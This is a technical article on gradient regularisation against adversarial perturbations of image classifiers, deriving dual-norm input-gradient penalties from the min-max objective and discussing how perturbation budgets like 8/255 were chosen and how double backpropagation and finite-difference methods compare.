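# Gradient regularisation against adversarial perturbations, and its dependence on a known perturbation budget

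## Adversarial perturbations and the perturbation budget

Gradient regularisation trains a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, so that a small hostile change to an input has little effect on the output. It adds a penalty to the training objective for the model's sensitivity to its input. In the standard derivation, the weight of this penalty depends on ε (epsilon), the size of the largest change an attacker may make. A defender who follows the derivation literally needs to know ε before training starts, and it is far from obvious how they would determine it.

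### Classifiers and the images that fool them

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. When the input is an image, x is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for models trained on ImageNet (a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes), has 150,528 of these numbers. A neural network uses them to compute a score for every class, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the classifier returns the most probable class as the label.

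The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ did on an image x whose correct label is y. It is usually cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to y. This is about 0.01 if the probability is 99% and about 4.6 if it is 1%. Training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation, continued back to the image, gives the input gradient ∇ₓL, the derivative of the loss with respect to the image. It has one entry for each number in the image, which gives how fast the loss changes as that number increases.

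Attackers used the input gradient before defenders did. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to make what is probably the best-known picture in the field, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces. It shows a photograph of a panda, a perturbation, and the sum of the two, which the network classifies as a gibbon. The perturbation changed each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and the change is invisible to the human eye.

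An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier err, and the alteration, δ, is an adversarial perturbation. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace such attacks back to 2004 and to spam filters, where an attacker might change every character of an e-mail. Later work on neural networks required the perturbation to be as small as possible, so its size had to be measured.

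Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a small change can have a large effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m. Moving every input by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by εmn. Each input moves only slightly, but every contribution has the same sign, so the total is large when n is large. If each change adds only 0.0001 to the score of a wrong class, 150,528 changes add about 15. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

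### Norms, and what 4/255 means

A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a perturbation. Three of them matter here:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, however many numbers change. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

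The perturbation budget ε is the largest size, measured in the chosen norm, that the attacker's perturbation δ may have, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls it the "adversarial manipulation budget". Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm lets the attacker move every value independently by up to 4 units either way, as *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) explains. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 116 to 124.

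A perturbation budget must be stated with its norm, because the same perturbation has a different size in each norm. If all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture move by exactly 4/255, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 0.016, an ℓ2 size of about 6.1 and an ℓ1 size of about 2,361. In general, for a fixed change per pixel, the ℓp budget is the ℓ∞ budget times d^(1/p), where d is the number of values in the image (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*). Papers also use different units, so the same budget may appear as 8, 8/255 or 0.031.

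The norm and the budget are part of the threat model, which must specify what the attacker can do and what the attacker knows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defences, assumes an attacker who knows the model completely, as does most work on gradient regularisation.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the formula:

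$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For each image x with label y, the attacker finds the inner maximum by picking the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss the most. The defender finds the outer minimum by picking the weights that minimise the average of those worst losses. The formula reduces to ordinary training when ε = 0. Otherwise, the problem is undefined until someone chooses a value of ε.

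Computing the inner maximum exactly is hopeless for networks of useful size, so everyone approximates it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does so in a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The fast gradient sign method changes every input value by the full ε, in the direction that the input gradient indicates will raise the loss. This is the worst perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget for logistic regression, because the model's logit is linear in the input. For a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. In a deep network, the loss has curvature, so the gradient changes as the input moves and a single step can miss the worst perturbation.

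Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many short steps, usually starting from a random point within the budget. After each step it recomputes the gradient and, if the perturbation has grown past ε, pulls it back to the edge of the budget. Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, at a budget of 8 units. The network classified 56.1% of the images correctly under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

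PGD can also fail, which makes a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed such failures to PGD's fixed step size and its reliance on the cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant changes none of the network's decisions, yet on one CIFAR-10 model it made the attack work again. That model's gradients had hidden its weakness without moving the decision boundary further from the inputs. This is called gradient masking, and it is an obvious worry about any defence that works by making gradients small.

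Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, has become the standard test. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images the previous ones failed on. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in their loss. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth doesn't use gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower robustness than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

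### Adversarial training, and two kinds of accuracy

The most direct defence, adversarial training, is to train on the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%, which is consistent with the explanation that random noise cancels out. Mądry and colleagues then found that FGSM training at large budgets produced networks with no resistance to PGD, so they trained on PGD images. With K attack steps per image, this takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training, and Shafahi and colleagues reported that the 7-step version took about four days on one graphics card for CIFAR-10. Much of the appeal of penalising the gradient instead is that it avoids this extra computation.

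Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb them within the budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for large networks, so papers report accuracy under a stated attack, which is an upper bound because a better attack can only lower it. Adversarial training usually raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 architecture of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

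Robust accuracy is always measured at some ε. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, report figures for a modern ImageNet network under AutoAttack. With ordinary training, it scored 84% on clean images and 0% at a budget of 1/255, a single unit per value. An adversarially trained version scored 77% on clean images, 72% at 1/255, 67% at 2/255 and 56% at 4/255. That version was trained against attacks of 4/255, which is its assumed budget. The actual budget is the ε that an attacker uses, and it can differ from the assumed one.

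### Where the usual budgets come from

In the ℓ∞ norm, most papers use a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. These values are benchmark conventions that nobody derived from studying attackers, and the reasons for them are weaker than their wide use suggests.

The oldest argument for a particular budget, and the closest to a principled one, comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so they argued that a classifier should not respond to differences smaller than that. This is reasonable, but it supports a budget below 1/255, and researchers now use 4/255 or 8/255. For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 for a different reason. Its pixels are nearly binary, so a digit stays legible under large changes.

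The budgets 0.3 and 8/255 became standard through Mądry and colleagues, who used them to train and test their networks. They wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, but their main text does not explain why they chose these two values over nearby ones. They do note an upper limit, since an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey. They also released their models and publicly invited attacks on them. Croce and colleagues note that testing new attacks on these models became common practice, and the budgets very likely spread with the models.

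Earlier defences on ImageNet used a budget of 16/255 against targeted attacks, in which the attacker must produce one particular wrong label. Untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label will do, are harder to defend against, and Shafahi and colleagues say that researchers typically use smaller budgets for this reason. With the same method and network, they reported about 43% robust accuracy at 2/255 and about 32% at 4/255. Qin and colleagues tested at both 4/255 and 16/255. *Fast is better than free* (2020) uses 2/255 and 4/255 for its ImageNet models, to allow comparison with the results of Shafahi and colleagues. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) justifies 4/255 only as "the common practice". The budget thus came down to a level at which defences had some success to report. This is sensible for a benchmark, because a test that every defence fails cannot rank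 them, but a budget chosen this way provides no information about attackers.

RobustBench then fixed 8/255 and 4/255 as the budgets of its leaderboards. Croce and colleagues took these values from the literature and reasoned that the perturbation should be small enough to leave the true label of the image unchanged. This can be checked by showing people the attacked images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, the best result at the time, and reports that people also misclassified many of the attacked images that this network got wrong. The rationale therefore fails for some of the images that now separate the top models on the leaderboard. The result does not show that a typical perturbation of this size makes an image unrecognisable to people, because these were the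 hardest images for a very robust network.

On a benchmark, the defender can find the attacker's ε in the leaderboard rules and train for it. Outside the benchmark there are no such rules, and real attackers may not keep to a budget at all. This directly affects gradient regularisation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use ε for both the size of the attack and the strength of the penalty, and they stress that this is deliberate. It is therefore unclear how a defender should choose the penalty strength without knowing the attacker's ε.

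## From the worst-case loss to a gradient penalty

A short calculation, starting from the inner maximum of the min-max objective, turns the budget ε into a penalty weight. Gradient regularisation replaces the loss near each image with a straight-line estimate, whose maximum has an exact formula, so there is no need to search for it with an attack. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) does this calculation for all ℓp norms at once, writing the budget ε as σ.

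### The straight-line estimate

Take one image x with label y, hold the weights fixed, and write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL at x. The first-order Taylor expansion of the loss is

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta = L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Changing the i-th input value by δᵢ therefore adds about gᵢδᵢ to the loss. This estimate ignores curvature, but the error is negligible for small enough perturbations.

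The clean loss L(x) does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the second term:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\; g\cdot\delta$$

Scaling a perturbation δ by any factor scales g·δ, the estimated increase in loss, by the same factor. An attacker who has not used the whole budget can therefore do better by scaling the perturbation up, so the best perturbation has a size of exactly ε. The largest increase is then ε times a number that depends only on the gradient and the norm, so the budget multiplies the penalty.

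### Why the penalty uses the dual norm

That number is the dual norm of g, the largest inner product that g can have with any perturbation of size one:

$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|u\|\le 1}\; g\cdot u$$

The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 (*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, 2021). So q is 1 when p = ∞, 2 when p = 2, and ∞ when p = 1.

The proof has two halves. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, puts a ceiling on what the attacker can gain:

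$$g\cdot\delta \;\le\; \|\delta\|_p\,\|g\|_q \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|g\|_q$$

It remains to find a perturbation that reaches the ceiling. Lyu and colleagues found it with Lagrange multipliers. At the best point on the edge of the budget, g must be parallel to the gradient of the constraint, because otherwise the attacker could slide along the edge and gain more. The i-th entry of the constraint's gradient has the sign of δᵢ and a magnitude proportional to |δᵢ|^(p−1). Each δᵢ must therefore have the same sign as gᵢ and a magnitude proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)). Rescaling the result to size ε gives

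$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\;\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{\frac{1}{p-1}}$$

Multiplying each δᵢ by gᵢ and adding up gives exactly ε‖g‖q, so the attacker reaches the upper bound. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) gives the same vector as the one that makes the dual-norm inequality an equality. The construction also applies outside image classification, and *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) uses a version of it to attack neural networks that manage financial risk.

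Lyu and colleagues then put this maximum back into the min-max objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,L(\theta,x,y) + \varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big\|_q\Big]$$

This is gradient regularisation with penalty weight λ = ε. The defender no longer has to solve an inner maximisation and can minimise a single expression.

The attacker's norm limits how far the input may move. The penalty uses the dual norm because it measures how much a movement within that limit can increase the loss for a given gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues stress that the dual norm appears only because the attacker can fit the perturbation to the gradient, entry by entry.

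Random noise of the same size changes the loss far less than an adversarial perturbation does. Suppose every entry of the gradient has size 0.0001 for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 4/255 matches the sign of every entry and raises the estimated loss by 0.236. Noise that moves each value up or down by 4/255 at random changes the estimate by zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.0006, which is 388 times smaller than the attacker's increase.

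### The penalty for each attack norm

The exponent 1/(p−1) determines how the attacker spreads the budget over the input. The table gives the result for the three usual norms, with an example in which the input has two values, the gradient is g = (3, −4) and the budget is 0.1.

| Attack norm | Worst perturbation | Penalty | Perturbation in the example | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
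| ℓ∞ | every value moves by ε, with the sign of its gradient entry | ε‖g‖₁ | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | ε g / ‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | only the value with the steepest gradient moves, by ε | ε‖g‖∞ | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 |

As p goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero, and every input value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, regardless of the gradient's size. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which therefore solves the linearised problem exactly for an ℓ∞ attacker. The matching penalty is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

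For p = 2 the exponent is 1 and the perturbation points along the gradient. For p = 1 the exponent is infinite. Each ratio |gᵢ|/‖g‖∞ is at most 1, so raising it to an infinite power leaves only the entry with the largest absolute value, and the attacker uses the whole budget on one value. The formula printed by Lyu and colleagues for this case selects the largest entry, but it should select the largest in absolute value. In the example it would move the first value and raise the estimate by 0.3 instead of 0.4.

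A budget of 0.1 allows a different amount of change in each norm, so the rises of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 do not show that ℓ∞ attackers are the most dangerous. In the ImageNet example, the ℓ2 budget that matches 4/255 is about 6.1. The ℓ2 norm of that gradient is 0.0388, and the product is again 0.236. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the estimated damage is about the same whichever norm the attacker uses, provided the gradient's entries have similar sizes and the budgets allow the same change per pixel.

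Lyu and colleagues preferred p = 2. They found the ℓ1 penalty unnatural because it does not treat all directions alike, and the ℓ∞ penalty unappealing because it acts on one entry at a time. These preferences are reasonable, but a defender facing an ℓ∞ attacker can't choose the attack norm. Lyu and colleagues' comparison of p = 2 and p = ∞ on MNIST was also limited. It measured errors on clean images, where a convolutional network had an error rate of 0.39% with p = 2 and 0.41% with p = ∞, a difference of two images in 10,000.

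### A linear classifier with numbers

A linear classifier shows how good the estimate is, because its true worst-case loss has a formula. Let the label y be 1 or −1 and let the score be w·x + b. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right, and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). An ℓ∞ attacker can lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁ and no more, so the true worst loss is

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\big)$$

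Goodfellow and colleagues derived this when they trained logistic regression against FGSM.

For an image with a margin of 2 and a classifier with ‖w‖₁ = 10, the clean loss is 0.127. The classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.119, and the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient is this probability times ‖w‖₁, or 1.19. The attacker needs ε = 2/10 = 0.2 to bring the margin to zero, which is the decision boundary.

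| Budget ε | Margin after the attack | True worst loss | Estimate: loss + ε × gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.187 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.365 |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.485 |

At ε = 0.05 the penalty accounts for 80% of the true rise in the loss. At ε = 0.3 it accounts for only 30%. The estimated loss of 0.485 corresponds to a 62% probability for the correct class, which would mean a correct classification, but the attacker has pushed this probability down to 27% and the classifier is wrong. The estimate does not reach 0.693, the loss at the decision boundary, until ε is about 0.475, more than twice the true distance to the boundary.

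The estimate is too low at every nonzero budget here because the logistic loss is convex, so its graph lies above its tangent lines. A deep network's loss need not be convex in the input, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

Adding the curvature term of the Taylor expansion improves the estimate, giving 0.200 at ε = 0.05 and 0.957 at ε = 0.3. Lyu and colleagues also went to second order, for p = 2, and concluded that the extra term is roughly ε²/2 times the squared gradient norm, similar to the penalty that results from training with Gaussian noise. But they replaced the curvature of the loss with an approximation, the Gauss-Newton matrix, that ignores the curvature of the network's output probabilities, which accounts for most of the loss's curvature in the logistic example. With this approximation, the second-order estimate at ε = 0.3 is only 0.548, so their conclusion that the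 second-order term largely duplicates the first seems premature.

A more serious problem appears when all the weights and the bias double. Every decision stays the same and the distance to the boundary stays at 0.2, but the margin is now 4 and ‖w‖₁ is 20. The classifier is more confident, so the gradient norm falls from 1.19 to 0.36. At ε = 0.3, the estimate of the worst-case loss falls from 0.485 to 0.126, while the true value rises from 1.313 to 2.127. A defender minimising the penalised loss would see this as a large improvement. This is a small example of gradient masking, which can occur even in logistic regression.

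Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, give a bound that explains the failure. Let ℓ be a loss that is negative exactly when the classifier is right, such as the highest wrong score minus the correct one. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed its straight-line estimate for perturbations of size up to ε. Then no perturbation of size less than ε can cause an error if

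$$\frac{-\ell(x)-\omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*}\;\ge\;\varepsilon$$

A small gradient therefore ensures robustness only if the gap between the current loss and the loss at which errors begin is also large, and the straight-line estimate is accurate. In the linear example, with minus the margin as ℓ, ω is zero and the bound is 2/10 = 0.2, exactly the distance to the boundary. Doubling the weights gives 4/20, which is still 0.2. Finlay and Oberman warn that the estimate can be badly wrong in networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The loss of such a network can climb steeply a short distance from a point where its gradient is small.

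The gradient penalty still tracks the damage better than an ordinary weight penalty does. Adding ε‖w‖₁ to the loss would penalise the original classifier by 0.5 at ε = 0.05, when the true damage is 0.074. Goodfellow and colleagues had a similar problem with a network on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 weight penalty with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, was still too strong and left the network with more than 5% error on its training set. They explained this by saying that the damage fades once a classifier is confident, while a weight penalty does not. The gradient penalty also fades, but the doubling example shows that it can do so when it should not.

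### Training on attacked images as a gradient penalty

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived the same result in a form that ties it more closely to adversarial training. Their Lemma 2 states that, to first order, an ℓp attack of size ε raises the loss by ε‖∇ₓL‖q. The training loss they then propose has half that weight:

$$L(x,y) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_q$$

The half comes from the way Goodfellow and colleagues trained against FGSM. They did not train on attacked images alone, but on the average of the clean loss and the attacked loss. With the straight-line estimate in place of the attacked loss, this average is

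$$\tfrac12 L(x,y) + \tfrac12\Big(L(x,y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_q\Big) = L(x,y)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_q$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show (Proposition 3) that, for small enough ε, training on an equal mix of clean images and one-step attacks of size ε amounts to penalising the dual norm of the input gradient with weight ε/2. FGSM training therefore amounts to an ℓ1 gradient penalty, and training on one-step ℓ2 attacks to an ℓ2 penalty.

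If clean images have a share α in the mix, the weight becomes (1 − α)ε. Mądry and colleagues train only on attacked images, so α = 0 and the weight is the full ε, as in Lyu and colleagues. A budget of 8/255 therefore gives a penalty weight of 0.031 with α = 0 or 0.016 with α = 0.5, even though the attacker is the same in both cases. Goodfellow and colleagues say that α = 0.5 was their initial guess and that they did not explore other values because it worked well enough.

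Proposition 3 holds only to first order. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe the ε/2 formula both as the average of the clean and attacked losses and as the loss after an attack of half the size. In the logistic example at ε = 0.05, the average is 0.164, the loss after a half-size attack is 0.160 and the penalised loss is 0.157, so the three nearly agree. At ε = 0.3 they differ widely, at 0.720, 0.474 and 0.306. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate for perturbations of finite size, though their experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that the first-order term dominates for small attacks.

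The two kinds of training may still move the weights differently. The worst perturbation depends on the weights, but people who train on attacked images usually hold it fixed while updating them. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016) treated this as an approximation in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*. They argued that the neglected term is generally not zero, because the perturbation is at the edge of the budget rather than at an unconstrained maximum.

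Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) had already proved otherwise in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, showing that the derivative of a maximum is, almost everywhere, the derivative taken with the maximiser held fixed. When the weights change slightly, the worst perturbation can only move along the edge of the budget, and at the worst point this movement does not change the loss to first order. The term neglected by holding the perturbation fixed is therefore zero, as long as the perturbation really is the worst one. A one-step attack finds the worst perturbation only for the linear approximation of the loss, so the equivalence again holds only to first order.

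### Double backpropagation, 1991 to 2015

The ℓ2 version of the penalty is much older than research on adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, trained character-recognition networks on the usual error plus a term that depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, argued that to generalise from its training set to a test set, a network should not change its output when the input changes slightly. They were not considering an attacker, so they had no perturbation budget to use as the penalty weight.

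*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) names double backpropagation as the earliest penalty on input derivatives its authors know of, and lists eight variants published between 1992 and 2018. It credits Gu and Rigazio with proposing a Jacobian penalty against adversarial attacks in 2014. According to Ororbia and colleagues, Gu and Rigazio applied the penalty one layer at a time because the full version was hard to compute. Also in 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues linearised the loss to obtain FGSM, but they trained on the attacked images and did not derive a gradient penalty for deep networks.

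Three groups worked on the worst-case problem in 2015. Lyu and colleagues formulated the penalty and believed theirs was the first general method to penalise the input gradient of the loss in complex models, overlooking earlier work by Drucker and Le Cun. Huang and colleagues started from the same min-max objective and listed the same three worst-case directions, for ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attackers.

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, came to the problem from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must hold up under the worst error in their data. That field already had cases in which a penalty and a worst case coincide exactly. One of those they cite concerns linear regression with a data matrix A, coefficients v and targets b:

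$$\min_v \max_{\|\Delta\|_F\le\gamma} \|(A+\Delta)v-b\|_2 \;=\; \min_v \;\|Av-b\|_2+\gamma\,\|v\|_2$$

Here Δ is the error in the data and ‖Δ‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The penalty weight equals the budget γ, however large γ is, because the length of the residual under the worst error grows linearly with γ. The logistic loss is nonlinear, so for a classifier the weight only approximately equals the budget.

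All three groups trained on perturbed images, even though Lyu and colleagues already had the penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found it surprising that Lyu and colleagues never compared this with training on the penalty itself. Lyu and colleagues also tested robustness with Gaussian noise instead of attacks, so their results are weak evidence of robustness to an attacker. On MNIST with strong noise, their method cut the error of a convolutional network from 20.17% to 14.36%.

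Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, wrote that they knew of no earlier analysis of how well double backpropagation works as a defence. Others doubted that it could be enough, and *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats the objection that a small gradient constrains the network only very near the training examples. The objection is fair, and the Taylor expansion has the same limitation.

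The old penalty also differs slightly from the worst-case one, which uses the gradient norm itself. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues identify double backpropagation with the ℓ2 case of their formula, but Drucker and Le Cun penalised the square of the norm, as Ross and Doshi-Velez describe it. Finlay and Oberman found an attacker for whom the square is correct. This attacker has no fixed budget and maximises the increase in loss minus s²/(2τ), where s is the size of the perturbation and a larger τ makes the deduction smaller. To first order, the loss increases by s‖g‖∗, so the best size is s = τ‖g‖∗ and the net gain is (τ/2)‖g‖∗². Such an attacker perturbs an image further when its gradient is larger, and a squared penalty accordingly acts most strongly on the images with the largest gradients.

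## Which gradient is penalised, and how

To update the weights θ, training needs the derivative of the whole training loss with respect to θ. The penalty is already a derivative with respect to the input, so it contributes a second derivative to the update. For half the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient g, this is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\;\tfrac12\|g\|_2^2=\sum_i g_i\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_i}$$

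A network with 25 million weights that classifies ImageNet pictures has nearly four trillion of these second derivatives, but nobody has to compute them one by one. Ororbia and colleagues point out that the sum is the rate at which the ordinary weight gradient ∇θL changes as the input moves along g. There are ways to compute or approximate this rate that take little computation, and some of them need a step size.

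### Training on a moved input

Lyu and colleagues avoid computing the second derivative. Their method finds the input gradient for each image, moves the image a distance σ in the worst direction for the chosen norm, and takes an ordinary training step on the moved image. This needs one more pass of backpropagation, which they estimate roughly doubles the training time.

In this method σ is both the distance the image moves and the weight of the penalty. Ororbia and colleagues separated the two, with φ for the distance and λ for the weight. If x̂ is the moved image, their method updates the weights using

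$$\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\varphi}\Big)\nabla_\theta L(x)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{\varphi}\,\nabla_\theta L(\hat x)$$

This is training on a mix of clean and perturbed images, with a share of λ/φ perturbed. When λ = φ, all the images are perturbed, which gives the method of Lyu and colleagues. When λ = φ/2, the mix is equal, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training. When λ = 0.01 and φ = 0.1, only 10% of the mix is perturbed.

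A defender who trains only on perturbed images therefore cannot choose the step size and the penalty weight separately, because both equal ε. Training on a mix of clean and perturbed images lets the defender change the step size while keeping the weight fixed.

### Double backpropagation

Double backpropagation computes the penalty's derivative exactly. The first backward pass computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The program records that pass, computes the norm of g, and backpropagates through the record to get the norm's gradient with respect to the weights. This method needs no step size, so ε can enter only through the penalty weight.

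Reports differ widely on how much training time double backpropagation saves compared with adversarial training. In *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2018) timed 10,000 training steps of 300 images each on CIFAR-10. Double backpropagation took 12 minutes, and adversarial training with a multi-step attack took more than 76. Finlay and Oberman used a much deeper CIFAR-10 network, which took 2.1 hours to train without a defence. Double backpropagation took about 9.9 hours and adversarial training with a 7-step attack took between 10.8 and 12.1, so the penalty saved less than a fifth of the time. The networks, the attacks and probably the software differed, and Yu and colleagues' large saving may not carry over to bigger models.

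### Finite differences

Finlay and Oberman wanted a method that would scale to ImageNet, so they estimated the gradient norm from two values of the loss. Let d be the direction of the input gradient, scaled to length one, and let h be a small step. Then

$$\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2\;\approx\;\left(\frac{L(x+h\,d)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

The program finds d with one pass of backpropagation and then treats it as a constant. Another pass differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights, so the program never differentiates through an earlier backpropagation. Training Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 network this way took about 5.2 hours. On ImageNet, training took 33 to 34 hours on four graphics cards, compared with 20.3 hours for ordinary training. Their figures give an increase of 61% to 67%, although they describe it as 50%.

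Whether finite differences save time over adversarial training also depends on the version of adversarial training. In the same experiments, they saved time only over training with the 7-step attack. The "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues took about two hours on CIFAR-10, no more than ordinary training.

Against an ℓ∞ attacker, each entry of d is the sign of the corresponding gradient entry, divided by √N, where N is the number of values in the image. The estimate then approaches ‖g‖₁²/N instead of ‖g‖₁². A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the same λ gives a much weaker penalty in this program than it would if it multiplied ‖g‖₁². Dividing by √N also makes the step smaller than h suggests. With pixel values between 0 and 1, h = 0.1 moves each value by only 0.46/255.

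The step does not have to equal the attacker's budget, although it affects the result. Finlay and Oberman varied it while keeping λ = 1:

| Step h | Change per pixel, in units of 1/255 | Clean error | Error under attack at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 39.7% | 51.0% |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 25.8% | 38.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 14.5% | 26.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 9.0% | 18.5% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 5.5% | 45.9% |
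| none (double backpropagation) | – | 12.6% | 34.0% |

The step of 0.1 was also the best at a budget of 8/255, so the same step, smaller than either budget, was best for both. This parameter needs care in a replication because Finlay and Oberman's 2019 preprint gives h = 0.01 for the model with 9.0% clean error, while the journal version gives 0.1.

In Ororbia and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the best step was twice the budget. They kept λ at 0.01 and generated the attacked images by running FGSM on an unregularised network with a budget of 0.05. The penalised networks classified 88.0% of these images correctly with a step of 0.01, 95.2% with a step of 0.05 and 97.4% with a step of 0.1, the largest they tried.

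The finite-difference approximation, with a fairly large step, beat the exact derivative, and Finlay and Oberman argue that this is because its error is useful. The exact gradient describes the loss only at the image itself, while the finite difference measures how much the loss rises over a distance h. If the loss curves upwards within that distance, the finite difference is larger than the gradient, so training also pushes the curvature down. This makes the method related to adversarial training with a very short step.

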